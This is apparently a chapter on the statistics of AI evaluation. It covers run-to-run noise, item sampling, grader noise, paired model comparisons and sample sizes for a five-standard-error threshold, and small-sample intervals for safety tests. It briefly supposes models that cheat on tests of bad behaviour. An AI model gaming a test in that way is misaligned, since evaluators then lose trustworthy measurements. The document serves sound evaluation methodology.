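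Some agents don't reliably finish their tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks from astronomy and genomics. The agents had to write code, and to find and operate specialised scientific models, such as one that estimates the distance of galaxies from images. They ran each configuration five times, and in 42 percent of cases the agent submitted an answer in some runs and ran out of time in others. Evaluators have to decide how to count unfinished runs, and leaving them out of the report hides much of the noise.

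A test's overall score can be steady even when scores on individual items vary. On *PLE* (2026), a test of physical engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.0, 49.3 and 50.6 percent in three runs with the same harness. Across seven harnesses, the gap between its highest and lowest scores on a single task over three runs averaged 15 points. An evaluator who picks out one alarming item from a safety test should therefore rerun that item several times before drawing conclusions.

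### Graders

Graders can also add noise. Suppose a model always answers all 100 items correctly, but the grader has an independent 5 percent chance of misgrading each answer. The score will average 95 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points between runs. Averaging more runs will reduce the variation, but the average will stay 5 points too low.

An evaluator can isolate this noise by grading the same model answers more than once. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, did this three times with a language model as the judge. For most of the models tested, the scores barely changed, and the variation was small compared with the gaps between models. This suggests that the judge added little noise on this benchmark, though it could have made the same mistakes each time.

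Different judges agree with each other much less. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often reached contrasting verdicts on the same input, and that they disagreed more on some aspects of safety than others. An evaluator who uses only one judge will not see this disagreement as run-to-run noise, because that judge's bias shifts the score in the same direction on every run.

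Even automatic code checks can vary. LeetCode rejects programs that take too long, and running time depends partly on the machine. Zhou and colleagues note that the same code could pass one time and fail the next, so their figure for the models' run-to-run noise includes some noise from the grader. About 7 percent of their runs ended in a time-limit failure.

Evaluations that use conversations need something to play the user, which adds another source of variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to simulate the user and others as judges. It also compares the final state of the simulated phone with the expected state, a check that doesn't depend on the judge models.

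### What repeated runs leave out

Bjarnason and colleagues ran every configuration on the same 500 tasks each time, so their standard deviations contain no item-sampling noise. For a model that solves about a third of the tasks, the formula for total variance gives a single-run standard error of 2.1 points. A run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points accounts for half of that variance. The other half, equivalent to another standard deviation of 1.5 points, comes from the choice of tasks, and more runs on the same tasks would not reveal it.

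In the extreme case, a model always gives the same answers, so its score is identical on every run. Error bars based on repeated runs then have zero length, even if the test has only 100 items and the score would easily differ by 5 points on another 100. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, a popular agent test with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on run-to-run noise alone.

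Small variation between runs can make a score look more precise than it is. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted the same 128 tasks four times each in two separate sessions. It scored about 20 percent, succeeding on 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other, a difference of 1.2 points. The run-to-run standard deviation for a session was about 1 point. But the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so the score depends heavily on how many tasks of each sort are in the set. With a new set of 128 similar tasks, the standard error would be about 3 points.

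### Comparing two models on the same items

Comparing two models on the same items removes much of the item-sampling noise from the gap between their scores. The same items tend to be hard for both models, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap. Run-to-run noise does not cancel, because it is independent for each model and the two run variances add. In the earlier example with 20 uncertain items, if two models had identical pass rates on every item, the gap would have no item-sampling noise but twice the run variance of a single model's score.

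Wang tested how far this holds by comparing every available pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in total. The plots leave out pairs whose scores were at least five standard errors apart, because Wang considers such differences beyond doubt. Among the remaining pairs, run-to-run noise was usually larger than item-sampling noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the standard error from item sampling was typically less than half that from reruns. On SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about a sixth for two versions of a model that started from the same point in training.

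The total noise was also predictable. When each model answers each item once, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually about the same as that of one model's score. For two models that each pass half the items on the programming test HumanEval, that is about 4 points if they are compared item by item. Treating their scores as independent would give nearly 6 points. Comparing them item by item and averaging over many runs would reduce the standard error to 1 or 2 points.

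On CRUXEval, another programming test, item-sampling noise was larger than run-to-run noise at a temperature of 0.2, but smaller at 0.8. Wang used only tests that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and points out that the results may not carry over to other evaluations. A test of bad behaviour could well be different. If two models each cheat consistently but in different situations, the item-sampling noise will not cancel and more runs will not help much.

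Zhou and colleagues measured the noise in one model's score, while Wang measured the noise in the gap between two, which is why Zhou and colleagues, unlike Wang, found that item-sampling noise dominates. In their data, run-to-run noise made up only about a quarter of the variance of a typical model's single-run score, and unlimited repetition would have narrowed its confidence interval by 14 percent. An evaluator who compares a model with a fixed danger line also has only one model's score, so no second model cancels the effect of an easy or hard set of items. That evaluator should usually spend the budget on more items, while someone comparing two models on an existing test will often gain more from extra runs.

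## Comparing two models: the right ratio and the testing it needs

To apply the threshold of five to two models, an evaluator has to divide the gap between their scores by the standard error of that gap. Researchers sometimes divide a score by its own standard deviation instead. On a pass/fail test, that ratio is almost useless for judging whether one model is better than another.

### Dividing a score by its own spread

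The average result of a pass/fail trial is the pass rate p, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other gives:

average / standard deviation = √(p / (1 − p))

The ratio depends on whether the evaluator counts passes or failures. This choice is often arbitrary in safety testing, since a test made of harmful requests can count either the refusals or the harmful answers. A model that passes 96 percent of its trials has a ratio of 4.9, just under the Rose criterion of five, but counting its failures gives a rate of 4 percent and a ratio of 0.2. The ratio also stays the same however many trials the evaluator runs, so it can't measure how precise the score is.

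Dividing the pass rate by its standard error gives a ratio that increases with more testing, but it still measures only how far the pass rate is from zero. At a pass rate of 50 percent, the ratio equals √n, where n is the number of items, so 25 items are enough for a ratio of five. Someone who answered 25 true/false questions by tossing a coin would typically reach about that ratio.

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten language models that differed only in the random numbers they started from, tested them on standard benchmarks, and divided the average score on each benchmark by the standard deviation across the ten models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, the models averaged 25.9 percent, about what guessing would give, and the ratio was 52. On HumanEval, where guessing gives nothing, they solved 11.9 percent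 of the programming problems, and the ratio was 6.8. The ratio was therefore nearly eight times as high on the test where the models were practically guessing as on the one where they could write some working programs. Subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing would reduce the MMLU ratio to 1.8.

Madaan and colleagues mainly used the ratio to compare two ways of scoring the same benchmark. This is a more reasonable use, but the ratio can still mislead. For tests with written answers, lower is better on their alternative score, so a model that improved while its noise stayed the same would get a lower ratio.

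### The gap between two scores

Suppose two models each take a separate set of n items. The noise in one score is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the variances add:

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Here SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. If both models have pass rates close to p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error of the gap is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Let d be the gap the evaluator wants to be able to detect, written as a fraction, so that 10 points is 0.10. Setting d equal to five standard errors and solving for n gives:

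items for each model = 50 × p(1 − p) / d²

Two models that take the same items usually need fewer. By Wang's rule of thumb, the variance of the gap is then only about p(1 − p)/n, which halves the requirement:

shared items = 25 × p(1 − p) / d²

The same formula applies when comparing one model with a fixed danger line, because the line adds no noise. The table shows how many items are needed when both models attempt each item once and pass about half of them.

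| Gap to detect | Ratio of 5, separate items (each model) | Ratio of 5, shared items | Ratio of 1.96, separate items (each model) | Ratio of 1.96, shared items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1,250 | 625 | 192 | 96 |
| 5 points | 5,000 | 2,500 | 768 | 384 |
| 2 points | 31,250 | 15,625 | 4,802 | 2,401 |
| 1 point | 125,000 | 62,500 | 19,208 | 9,604 |

Reaching a ratio of five takes about 6.5 times as many items as reaching the conventional 1.96. Even when both models answer the same items, detecting a 2-point gap at this ratio takes more questions than the 14,042 in MMLU. The number of items needed falls as the pass rate moves away from 50 percent. At a pass rate of 90 percent, it is 36 percent of the figure in the table, or 225 shared items for a 10-point gap, although the formulas become less reliable as the pass rate approaches 0 or 100 percent.

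The 1.96 columns understate how many items the conventional test needs, because it would miss a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors half the time. People who plan experiments usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, which requires a true gap of 2.80 standard errors. For a true gap of 10 points, reaching 2.80 standard errors takes 196 shared items, and reaching five takes 625. If the evaluator declares a difference only when the observed gap is at least five standard errors, an 80 percent chance of detection requires 853 items.

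When two models score close together, the ratio can be far below five even on a large benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a gap of 0.46 points between Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The ratio is just under 2. If the true gap were 0.46 points, reaching a ratio of five would take about 65,000 items.

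### Counting disagreements

The rule of thumb is only an average, and an evaluator with both models' results on every item can do better. When each model attempts each item once, the items that both pass or both fail add nothing to the gap. Only the disagreements matter. If model A alone passes a items and model B alone passes b, then:

ratio ≈ (a − b) / √(a + b)

If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √(a + b), which is the noise in the formula.

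Suppose model A passes 60 of 100 items and model B passes 50. If A passes 30 items that B fails, and B passes 20 that A fails, the ratio is 10/√50, or 1.4, the same as separate sets of items would give. If those counts are 15 and 5, the ratio is 2.2, and if they are 10 and 0, it is 3.2. The scores are the same in all three cases, so a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which ratio is right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about testing whether a compressed model still matches the original: the noise depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the benchmark is.

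The ratio is highest when every disagreement favours the same model, in which case it equals the square root of the number of disagreements. Reaching a ratio of five therefore takes at least 25 disagreements. The same arithmetic applies to Rose and Weimer's picture, in which a black disk became clearly visible once it removed about 25 dots.

Small tests of similar systems often have too few disagreements to reach a ratio of five. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 items, and its top five fine-tuned systems disagree with each other on an average of 3.6 percent of them, or about 12 items. Even if all 12 favored the same system, the ratio would be only 3.4. *PolyRoute* uses a lower standard, an 80 percent chance of detection with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The smallest gap it could detect among these systems by that standard is 3.6 points, but the largest gap between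 any two is 2.8. It does not rank systems within a single language, because each language has only about 26 items.

Miller expresses the benefit of shared items through the correlation r between the two models' item results. If the two scores have equal standard errors, sharing items multiplies the variance of the gap by 1 − r. Wang's rule of thumb corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Kotawala's data support that figure. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, a comparison on shared items needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than one that treated the scores as independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.53. However, the saving ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 times. For a 10-point gap at a pass rate of one half, that would be anything from about 940 items down to 232. (Kotawala attributes the independent calculation to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula already assumes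 shared items.)

Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which most items are either easy or hard for both models being compared. Under its assumptions, differences between items account for half the variance of a single score, and luck on individual trials accounts for the other half. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the first half and doubles the second, so the total variance does not change. The rule is less accurate when many items are moderately difficult, because luck then accounts for more of the variance. Wang also notes that the rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models are close to guessing.

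Standard software can also give the wrong number of items. In one of Kotawala's examples, two models pass 65 and 60 percent of the items, and their results have a correlation (r) of 0.3. An 80 percent chance of detecting the gap requires 1,028 items. Three of the five calculation methods Kotawala checked give 515 if the user multiplies the figure for one model by 1 − r, because that leaves out the second model's noise. A signal-to-noise ratio of five would require about 3,270 items.

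A comparison can miss the threshold even with many shared questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The best and worst models were 5.3 points apart, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the ratio was about 4. At the same noise level, reaching a ratio of five would take about 2,200 questions. Three of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

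Developers sometimes need to show that two models are nearly the same, as Anthropic did when it argued that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model. A small observed difference is not enough, because a small test can easily miss a large true difference. The developer has to choose the largest acceptable difference and then show that the true difference is smaller. If the largest acceptable difference is 5 points and the true difference is zero, the test has to resolve 5 points, which takes 2,500 shared items at a ratio of five. If the true difference is 2 points, the test has to resolve the remaining 3, which takes about 6,900 items.

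### How far repeated trials help

Writing more items is expensive, especially when only a few experts in a dangerous field can write them. Running the existing items again is usually cheaper. Miller's sample-size formula includes both options. With R runs for each model and a ratio of five, it becomes:

items = 25 × (item variance of the gap + run variance of A / R + run variance of B / R) / d²

The item variance of the gap measures how much the difference between the two models' pass rates changes from item to item. It is zero if one model is better by the same amount on every item, and large if the models are good at different things. More runs reduce the other two terms but not this one.

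Miller works through an example in which the items' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent and the two models' pass rates have a correlation of 0.5. Under these assumptions, the run variance is 1/6 for each model and the item variance of the gap is 1/12, which Miller mistakenly gives as 1/9. With the corrected value, detecting a 10-point gap at a ratio of five takes the following amounts of testing.

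| Runs for each model | Items needed | Trials for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,042 | 1,042 |
| 2 | 625 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 417 | 1,668 |
| 10 | 292 | 2,920 |
| Unlimited | 209 | Unlimited |

Running each item ten times reduces the number of items needed by 72 percent but nearly triples the number of trials. That is worthwhile if an expert needs a day to write an item and the model needs a minute to answer it. It may not be for long agent tasks, where one trial can cost more than writing a simple question. With fewer than 209 items, no number of runs would raise the signal-to-noise ratio to five. With 100 items, the smallest gap that could reach a ratio of five would be 14 points, even if the evaluator knew both models' exact pass rates on every item.

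The single-run figure of 1,042 is also well above the 625 from Wang's rule. Miller's example has many items of medium difficulty, so chance affects its scores more than it affects scores on the typical benchmark in Wang's data.

Miller recommends that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions. This is based on a calculation that 969 questions give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point gap when there is no run-to-run noise. Correcting the slip reduces that number to about 727, and raising the ratio from 2.80 to five then increases it to about 2,300. A thousand questions is a sensible size for conventional testing but too few for a 3-point gap under the Rose criterion.

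In some tests, an evaluator can remove run-to-run noise without repeating the test. If the model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, with no written reasoning, the evaluator can use the probability the model gives to the correct option as the score. In Miller's example, this is as good as unlimited runs. This method does not work for agents or for models that reason before answering, so it doesn't help with most of the hardest safety tests.

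Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce run variance. Suppose the items are true/false questions, with pass rates again spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always passes the items it used to pass more than half the time and always fails the rest. Its average score stays at 50 percent. The run variance disappears, but the item variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total noise in a single run is the same as before, but repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

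### What 164 items can detect

The table applies the threshold of five to Wang's standard errors for HumanEval, which has 164 items, in the case where both models pass about half the items.

| Design | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed at 1.96 | Gap needed at five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items, one trial each | 5.5 points | 11 points | 28 points |
| Separate items, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points | 20 points |
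| Same items, one trial each | 4 points | 8 points | 20 points |
| Same items, averaged over many runs | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points | 5 to 10 points |

An evaluator who ignores the pairing and runs each model once needs a gap of nearly 30 points to reach the threshold of five. One model would have to pass about 64 percent of the problems and the other 36 percent, a difference most people would notice without statistics. Comparing the models item by item reduces the required gap to about 20 points and requires no new data. Averaging many runs as well reduces it to between 5 and 10 points. With a test of this size, the evaluator needs both steps to apply the threshold to the differences one might expect between successive models.

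### Items that come in groups

These calculations assume that the items are unrelated, but many tests contain groups of similar items, such as several questions about one passage or several wordings of one harmful request. A model that fails one item in a group will probably fail the others, so each extra item in the group adds less information than an unrelated one would.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses a correction from survey research called the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping increases the variance. For groups of equal size B, it is approximately:

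design effect = 1 + r(B − 1)

Here r is the correlation between results within a group. For example, if a test has 100 harmful requests, each worded in five ways, and the correlation between wordings is 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 500 items then give as much information as about 167 unrelated ones, and a ratio of five calculated as if the items were unrelated is really 2.9.

Miller's clustered standard error makes the correction directly from the results, and the groups can have different sizes. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each item's result, adds up these deviations within each group, and squares each group's total. The evaluator then adds up the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of items. If the items in a group are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If the deviations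 in a group all have the same sign, the group's total is large, which makes the standard error large too.

Miller tried the correction on three tests, using results from Anthropic's models, and it made a big difference on two of them. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Correcting for clustering raised its standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so its 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 unrelated ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, so an uncorrected ratio of five would fall to 1.6. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose by 10 percent.

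To compare two models, the evaluator applies the same procedure to the item-by-item differences between them. Grouping may then matter less, because a passage that is hard for both models has little effect on the gap. It can still matter a lot if each model has its own strong subjects. Kotawala compared adjacent models among the top ten on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. When Kotawala treated the 12,032 items as independent, four of the nine gaps were smaller than 2.80 standard errors. Grouping the items by their 14 subjects raised the count to six, and two gaps that had seemed comfortably large needed more than three times as many items.

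Evaluators need to group by subject if they want to make a claim about academic knowledge in general, because another 14 subjects might have favoured the other model. If the claim is only about these 14 subjects, they aren't a sample from a larger set and the correction is unnecessary. The same choice arises for a biology test whose questions cover a handful of pathogens.

### Three comparisons on SWE-bench

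Bjarnason and colleagues ran 60,000 attempts at software tasks, and their results include both clear and close comparisons between models. Their standard deviations measure only run-to-run noise, so the ratios below apply only to the 500 tasks in the test. If each model is run once, the noise in the gap between their scores is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. Averaging ten runs per model divides that noise by √10.

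| Comparison | Scores (standard deviations) | Ratio, one run each | Ratio, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, usual temperature and zero | 31.4% (1.0) and 20.4% (1.0) | 7.8 | 25 |
| DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature, R2E-Gym and nano-agent | 34.4% (1.5) and 31.4% (1.0) | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent, temperature zero and usual | 63.8% (1.6) and 63.5% (1.1) | 0.15 | 0.5 |

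Each row compares one model under two settings, but the calculation would be the same for two different models. In the first row, the 11-point gap is about 8 times the noise even with one run per setting, so temperature clearly matters for DeepSWE-preview. In the last row, the gap is 0.3 points and the noise in a single comparison is nearly 2 points. Even with ten runs per setting, the ratio is only 0.5. Devstral-2 might be slightly better at one temperature, but we can't tell which from these data.

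Whether the middle row reaches the threshold of five depends on the number of runs. A developer who tried each scaffold once would have little reason to believe in a 3-point advantage for R2E-Gym, but averaging ten runs raises the signal-to-noise ratio to 5.3. That figure could be off by nearly a fifth, because the standard deviations are estimated from only ten runs.

Including the noise from the choice of tasks would lower all these ratios. For 500 tasks and pass rates like those in the first row, Wang's rule gives a total standard error of about 2 points for single runs, which lowers the ratio from 7.8 to between 5 and 6. The gap in the first row would probably also appear on a new set of similar tasks. The result in the middle row is less secure, because ten runs don't reduce the noise from the choice of tasks.

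Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a given improvement at the usual 5 percent false alarm rate. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which was typical in their data, a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs for each agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. For the true improvement to equal five standard errors, each agent would need 29 runs for a 2-point improvement and 113 for a 1-point improvement. At 500 tasks a run, 113 runs would be 56,500 attempts for each agent, almost as many as in their whole study.

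### A ratio for choosing benchmarks

Some AI researchers already use a signal-to-noise ratio that is unrelated to Rose's. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, examines which benchmarks help developers make decisions with little compute. A developer choosing between two collections of training text will often train a small model on each, then train the large model on the collection that gave the better result. This works only if the small models rank in the same order as the large ones would.

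Heineman and colleagues measured the signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of computing power. They measured the noise as the standard deviation of the score across a training run's last few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved shortly before training ends. They divided both by the average score to compare benchmarks with different units, and then divided the signal by the noise.

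The signal-to-noise ratio was tested on models trained on 25 different text collections. A benchmark's decision accuracy is the share of all pairs of collections that small models rank in the same order as models with about a billion parameters do. Guessing would give 50 percent. The ratio explained 63 percent of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone had much of a relationship with it. The ratio is therefore useful for picking benchmarks during development.

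A ratio of five on this scale is much weaker evidence than a ratio of five between two models. The signal is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models in the group, and most pairs are much closer. If 25 models were evenly spaced across a range of five standard deviations, neighbours would be about 0.2 standard deviations apart. The range also tends to grow with the number of models, even if they are all equally good. With Gaussian noise, 25 identical models tested once each would have an expected ratio of 3.9 by chance alone.

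Published decision accuracies vary widely among benchmarks with ratios near this level. For predictions from models with 150 million parameters, SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, and CommonsenseQA both had a ratio of 5.5, but their decision accuracies were 55 and 69 percent respectively. The average of four programming tests had the same ratio and a decision accuracy of 80 percent. Some benchmarks with far higher ratios also had low decision accuracy, such as SQuAD, a reading test with a ratio of 24 and a decision accuracy of 60 percent.

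The ratio also changes with the models being compared. SocialIQA's ratio was 8.7 for models comparable to one with 1.5 billion parameters but 1.95 for models comparable to one with 32 billion, because the larger models' scores were closer together. A developer therefore can't rely on one ratio for a benchmark across every later generation of models. Checkpoint noise also leaves out item-sampling noise, since every checkpoint answers the same questions. Outside evaluators usually can't measure checkpoint noise because they receive only the finished model.

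Heineman and colleagues also used the ratio to improve benchmarks. In one change, they scored the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of whether the model's own answer is right. On a set of mathematics problems that the small models could hardly solve, this raised the ratio from 1.9 to 89 and the decision accuracy from 51 to 90 percent. A similar score might reveal early progress towards a dangerous skill, although a model can give more probability to a correct answer without being able to produce it.

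Another change was to keep only the subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios. A set of 16 MMLU subjects chosen this way predicted rankings 2.6 points better than the full test. Doing the same in a safety test would be risky, because removing the noisiest topics from a test of weapons knowledge would make the score steadier but might also remove the topic in which a new model had become dangerous.

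## Why few trials, zero scores and rare failures break the ratio

Rose's formula works when the noise is about the same with and without the signal and the counts are large enough to follow a bell curve. Safety tests often meet neither condition, because many have few trials and a good score on a test of bad behaviour is close to zero.

Suppose model A passes 10 out of 10 trials and model B passes 0 out of 10. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero for both scores, because either p or 1 − p is zero. The 100-point gap between the models then has an estimated noise of zero, which makes the signal-to-noise ratio infinite. That estimate can't be right, because a model with a true pass rate of 90 percent would pass all 10 trials about 35 percent of the time, and the true standard error of its score is 9.5 points.

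### Ten against zero

Fisher's exact test, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1922, counts possible outcomes instead of relying on the bell curve. If the two models were equally good, any 10 of the 20 trials would be equally likely to be the passes. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 trials out of 20, and only one of them gives every pass to model A, so the chance of that result is 1 in 184,756.

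On the bell curve, the chance of luck producing a gap of at least five standard errors is about 1 in 3.5 million. A result of ten passes against zero, with ten trials for each model, is about 19 times more likely to come from luck, which makes it equivalent to a gap of 4.4 standard errors. Even when one model always passes and the other always fails, 12 trials each are too few, because the chance of that result is 1 in 2.7 million. Meeting the threshold of five takes at least 13 trials each.

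Fisher's test is conservative because it treats the total number of passes as fixed. An unconditional test instead covers every pass rate p that the two models might share. The chance that A passes all ten trials and B fails all ten is p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰, which peaks at 2⁻²⁰, or about 1 in a million, when p is one half. With this test, 11 trials for each model are enough.

Both tests assume that the trials are independent, as they would be if each model had its own items. If the models share ten items, the result could be weaker evidence. Suppose half of all possible items suit only model A and the other half suit only model B, so that the models are equally good overall. The chance that ten random items all suit model A is then 1 in 1,024. An evaluator who cannot rule out such a split needs 22 shared items on which the models disagree, all in A's favour. This is slightly fewer than the 25 that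 the square-root formula for disagreements requires.

### Less extreme scores

The usual formula also goes wrong when neither score is perfect. The table shows four results, each with ten independent trials per model. For each result, it gives the formula's ratio, then the chance under Fisher's test of a gap in A's favour at least as large as the one observed.

| Passes out of 10 (A and B) | Ratio from the usual formula | Chance under Fisher's test | Equivalent in standard errors |
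|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | Infinite | 1 in 184,756 | 4.4 |
| 10 and 1 | 9.5 | 1 in 16,796 | 3.9 |
| 9 and 1 | 6.0 | 1 in 1,829 | 3.3 |
| 8 and 2 | 3.4 | 1 in 87 | 2.3 |

None of the first three results clears the threshold of five, though an evaluator who relied on the formula would conclude that they all do. The formula estimates the noise from the observed scores, and this estimate is too low when scores are near 0 or 100 percent.

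A single trial can also change the strength of the evidence a lot, because each model can get only 11 different scores on a test this short. If model B passes one trial instead of none, luck alone is 11 times more likely to produce the result. Each model would then need 15 trials to meet the threshold.

### Which noise to use

The noise in a faint image is almost the same whether or not the feature is there, but the noise in a pass/fail score depends on the failure rate, and the difference can be enough to change the conclusion. Suppose a developer tolerates bad behaviour in at most 5 percent of trials, and a model behaves badly in 16 trials out of 100, which is 11 points above the limit. If the developer calculates the noise from the observed 16 percent, the standard error is 3.7 points and the ratio is 3.0. With the 5 percent limit instead, the standard error is 2.2 points and the ratio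 is just over the threshold of five.

The second calculation is better here because the developer wants to know whether a model exactly at the line could have scored this badly by chance. But the bell curve understates that chance. The true chance of 16 or more failures is about 1 in 27,000, which is 130 times what the bell curve gives for five standard errors. As with small photon counts, unusually high results are more common than the curve predicts. The exact probability corresponds to about 4.0 standard errors.

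Unusually low counts have the opposite problem, because a model can't have fewer than zero failures. Even zero failures in 100 trials is only 2.3 standard errors below the 5 percent line, so a test of this size can never reach a ratio of five for a model below the line. The exact calculation requires 294 trials without a failure.

The same problem occurs at the top of the scale. If the danger line is 80 percent, a model has to pass at least 68 trials in a row to make luck as unlikely as the threshold of five requires. On a 30-item test with one run, even a perfect score would fall short. A developer who adopts the threshold without checking this could build a test that cannot flag any model as dangerous.

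### How often the usual error bars fail

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how much these problems affect ordinary error bars in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result that the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a bell curve. It justifies the usual error-bar formula only for large samples.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests so that they would know the true pass rates. They drew 100 rates at random between 0 and 100 percent and generated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They calculated intervals for all 80,000 tests and counted how many contained the true rate. A 95 percent interval should contain it 95 percent of the time. With 100 items, the usual interval did so 92.5 percent of the time, missing it one and a half times as often as it should. It did worse on smaller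 tests.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, also performed poorly. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary. If the model passed every item, every new sample contains only passes, so the bootstrap also gives an error bar of zero length.

Bowyer and colleagues found these failures in real results on a 20-question tool-use test from the software company LangChain, in which agents had to spell out strings of letters using a separate tool for each letter. Some of the usual error bars they calculated had zero length, and others extended beyond the possible range of scores. With 20 questions, the usual 95 percent interval extends past 100 percent when a model gets 17, 18 or 19 right.

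The 92.5 percent figure is an average over all pass rates, and the intervals contain the true rate less often when it is near 0 or 100 percent. If a model's true rate of bad behavior is 5 percent, the usual interval from 100 trials contains that rate about 88 percent of the time. About 12 percent of the time, the whole interval lies below the true rate, which makes the model look safer than it is. The whole interval lies above the true rate less than half a percent of the time.

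### Intervals for small tests

For tests with independent items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval as a replacement. Both contained the true value close to the intended 95 percent of the time at all four test sizes.

The Wilson interval corrects the usual formula's noise estimate by calculating the standard error at each possible pass rate instead of at the observed score. A pass rate is in the interval if the observed score is within 1.96 of that rate's standard errors. For zero passes in n trials, the 95 percent interval runs from zero to z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. Model B's interval in the main example is therefore 0 to 28 percent.

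The Bayesian interval takes three steps:

1. The evaluator starts by treating every pass rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible.
2. After the test, the evaluator gives each pass rate p a weight equal to the chance that it would produce the observed results. For S passes and F failures, the weight is pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. For model A, with ten passes and no failures, this is p¹⁰, so a rate of 90 percent has a weight of 0.35 and a rate of 50 percent has a weight of only 0.001.
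3. The evaluator cuts off 2.5 percent of the total weight at each end. In model A's case, the share of the weight below any rate p is p¹¹. The lower limit is the rate at which p¹¹ equals 0.025, or 71.5 percent, and the upper limit is 99.8 percent.

Model B's interval is the mirror image, from 0.2 to 28.5 percent. For other scores, the weights follow a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, and standard software can calculate the interval's limits.

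To compare two models, Bowyer and colleagues repeatedly draw a random pass rate from each model's distribution and count how often each model is ahead. In the ten-against-zero example, the exact chance that B is really the better model is 1 in 705,432. With 12 trials for each model, if A passed all of them and B passed none, that chance would be small enough to meet a threshold of five. The sample code from Bowyer and colleagues draws only 2,000 pairs, which is plenty for a 95 percent interval, but B would almost certainly not be ahead in any of them. Applying a threshold of five therefore requires the exact formula or many millions of draws.

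The simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian method, because they drew the true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried true rates clustered around particular values. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but this problem shrank as the tests grew. On small tests with grouped items, Miller's clustered standard errors also produced intervals with too little coverage, and only a Bayesian method that accounted for the groups gave the right coverage.

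The simulations tested confidence levels only up to 99.5 percent, far below the 99.99994 percent that five standard errors implies, so they don't show how well these methods work at a threshold of five. The Wilson interval becomes noticeably inaccurate at that threshold. With zero passes in 100 trials and z set to five, its upper limit is 20 percent, while an exact calculation gives 14 percent.

### Zero failures

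A model that never misbehaves in a test may still misbehave sometimes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test with no failures, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below the p that makes this chance 5 percent.

For small p, the chance of zero events in n trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, is approximately e⁻ⁿᵖ. Setting this chance to 0.05, or about e⁻³, gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n. To match the strictness of a threshold of five, we set it to 3 in 10 million, or about e⁻¹⁵, which gives an upper bound of about 15/n.

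| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Highest failure rate at the strictness of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.15% |

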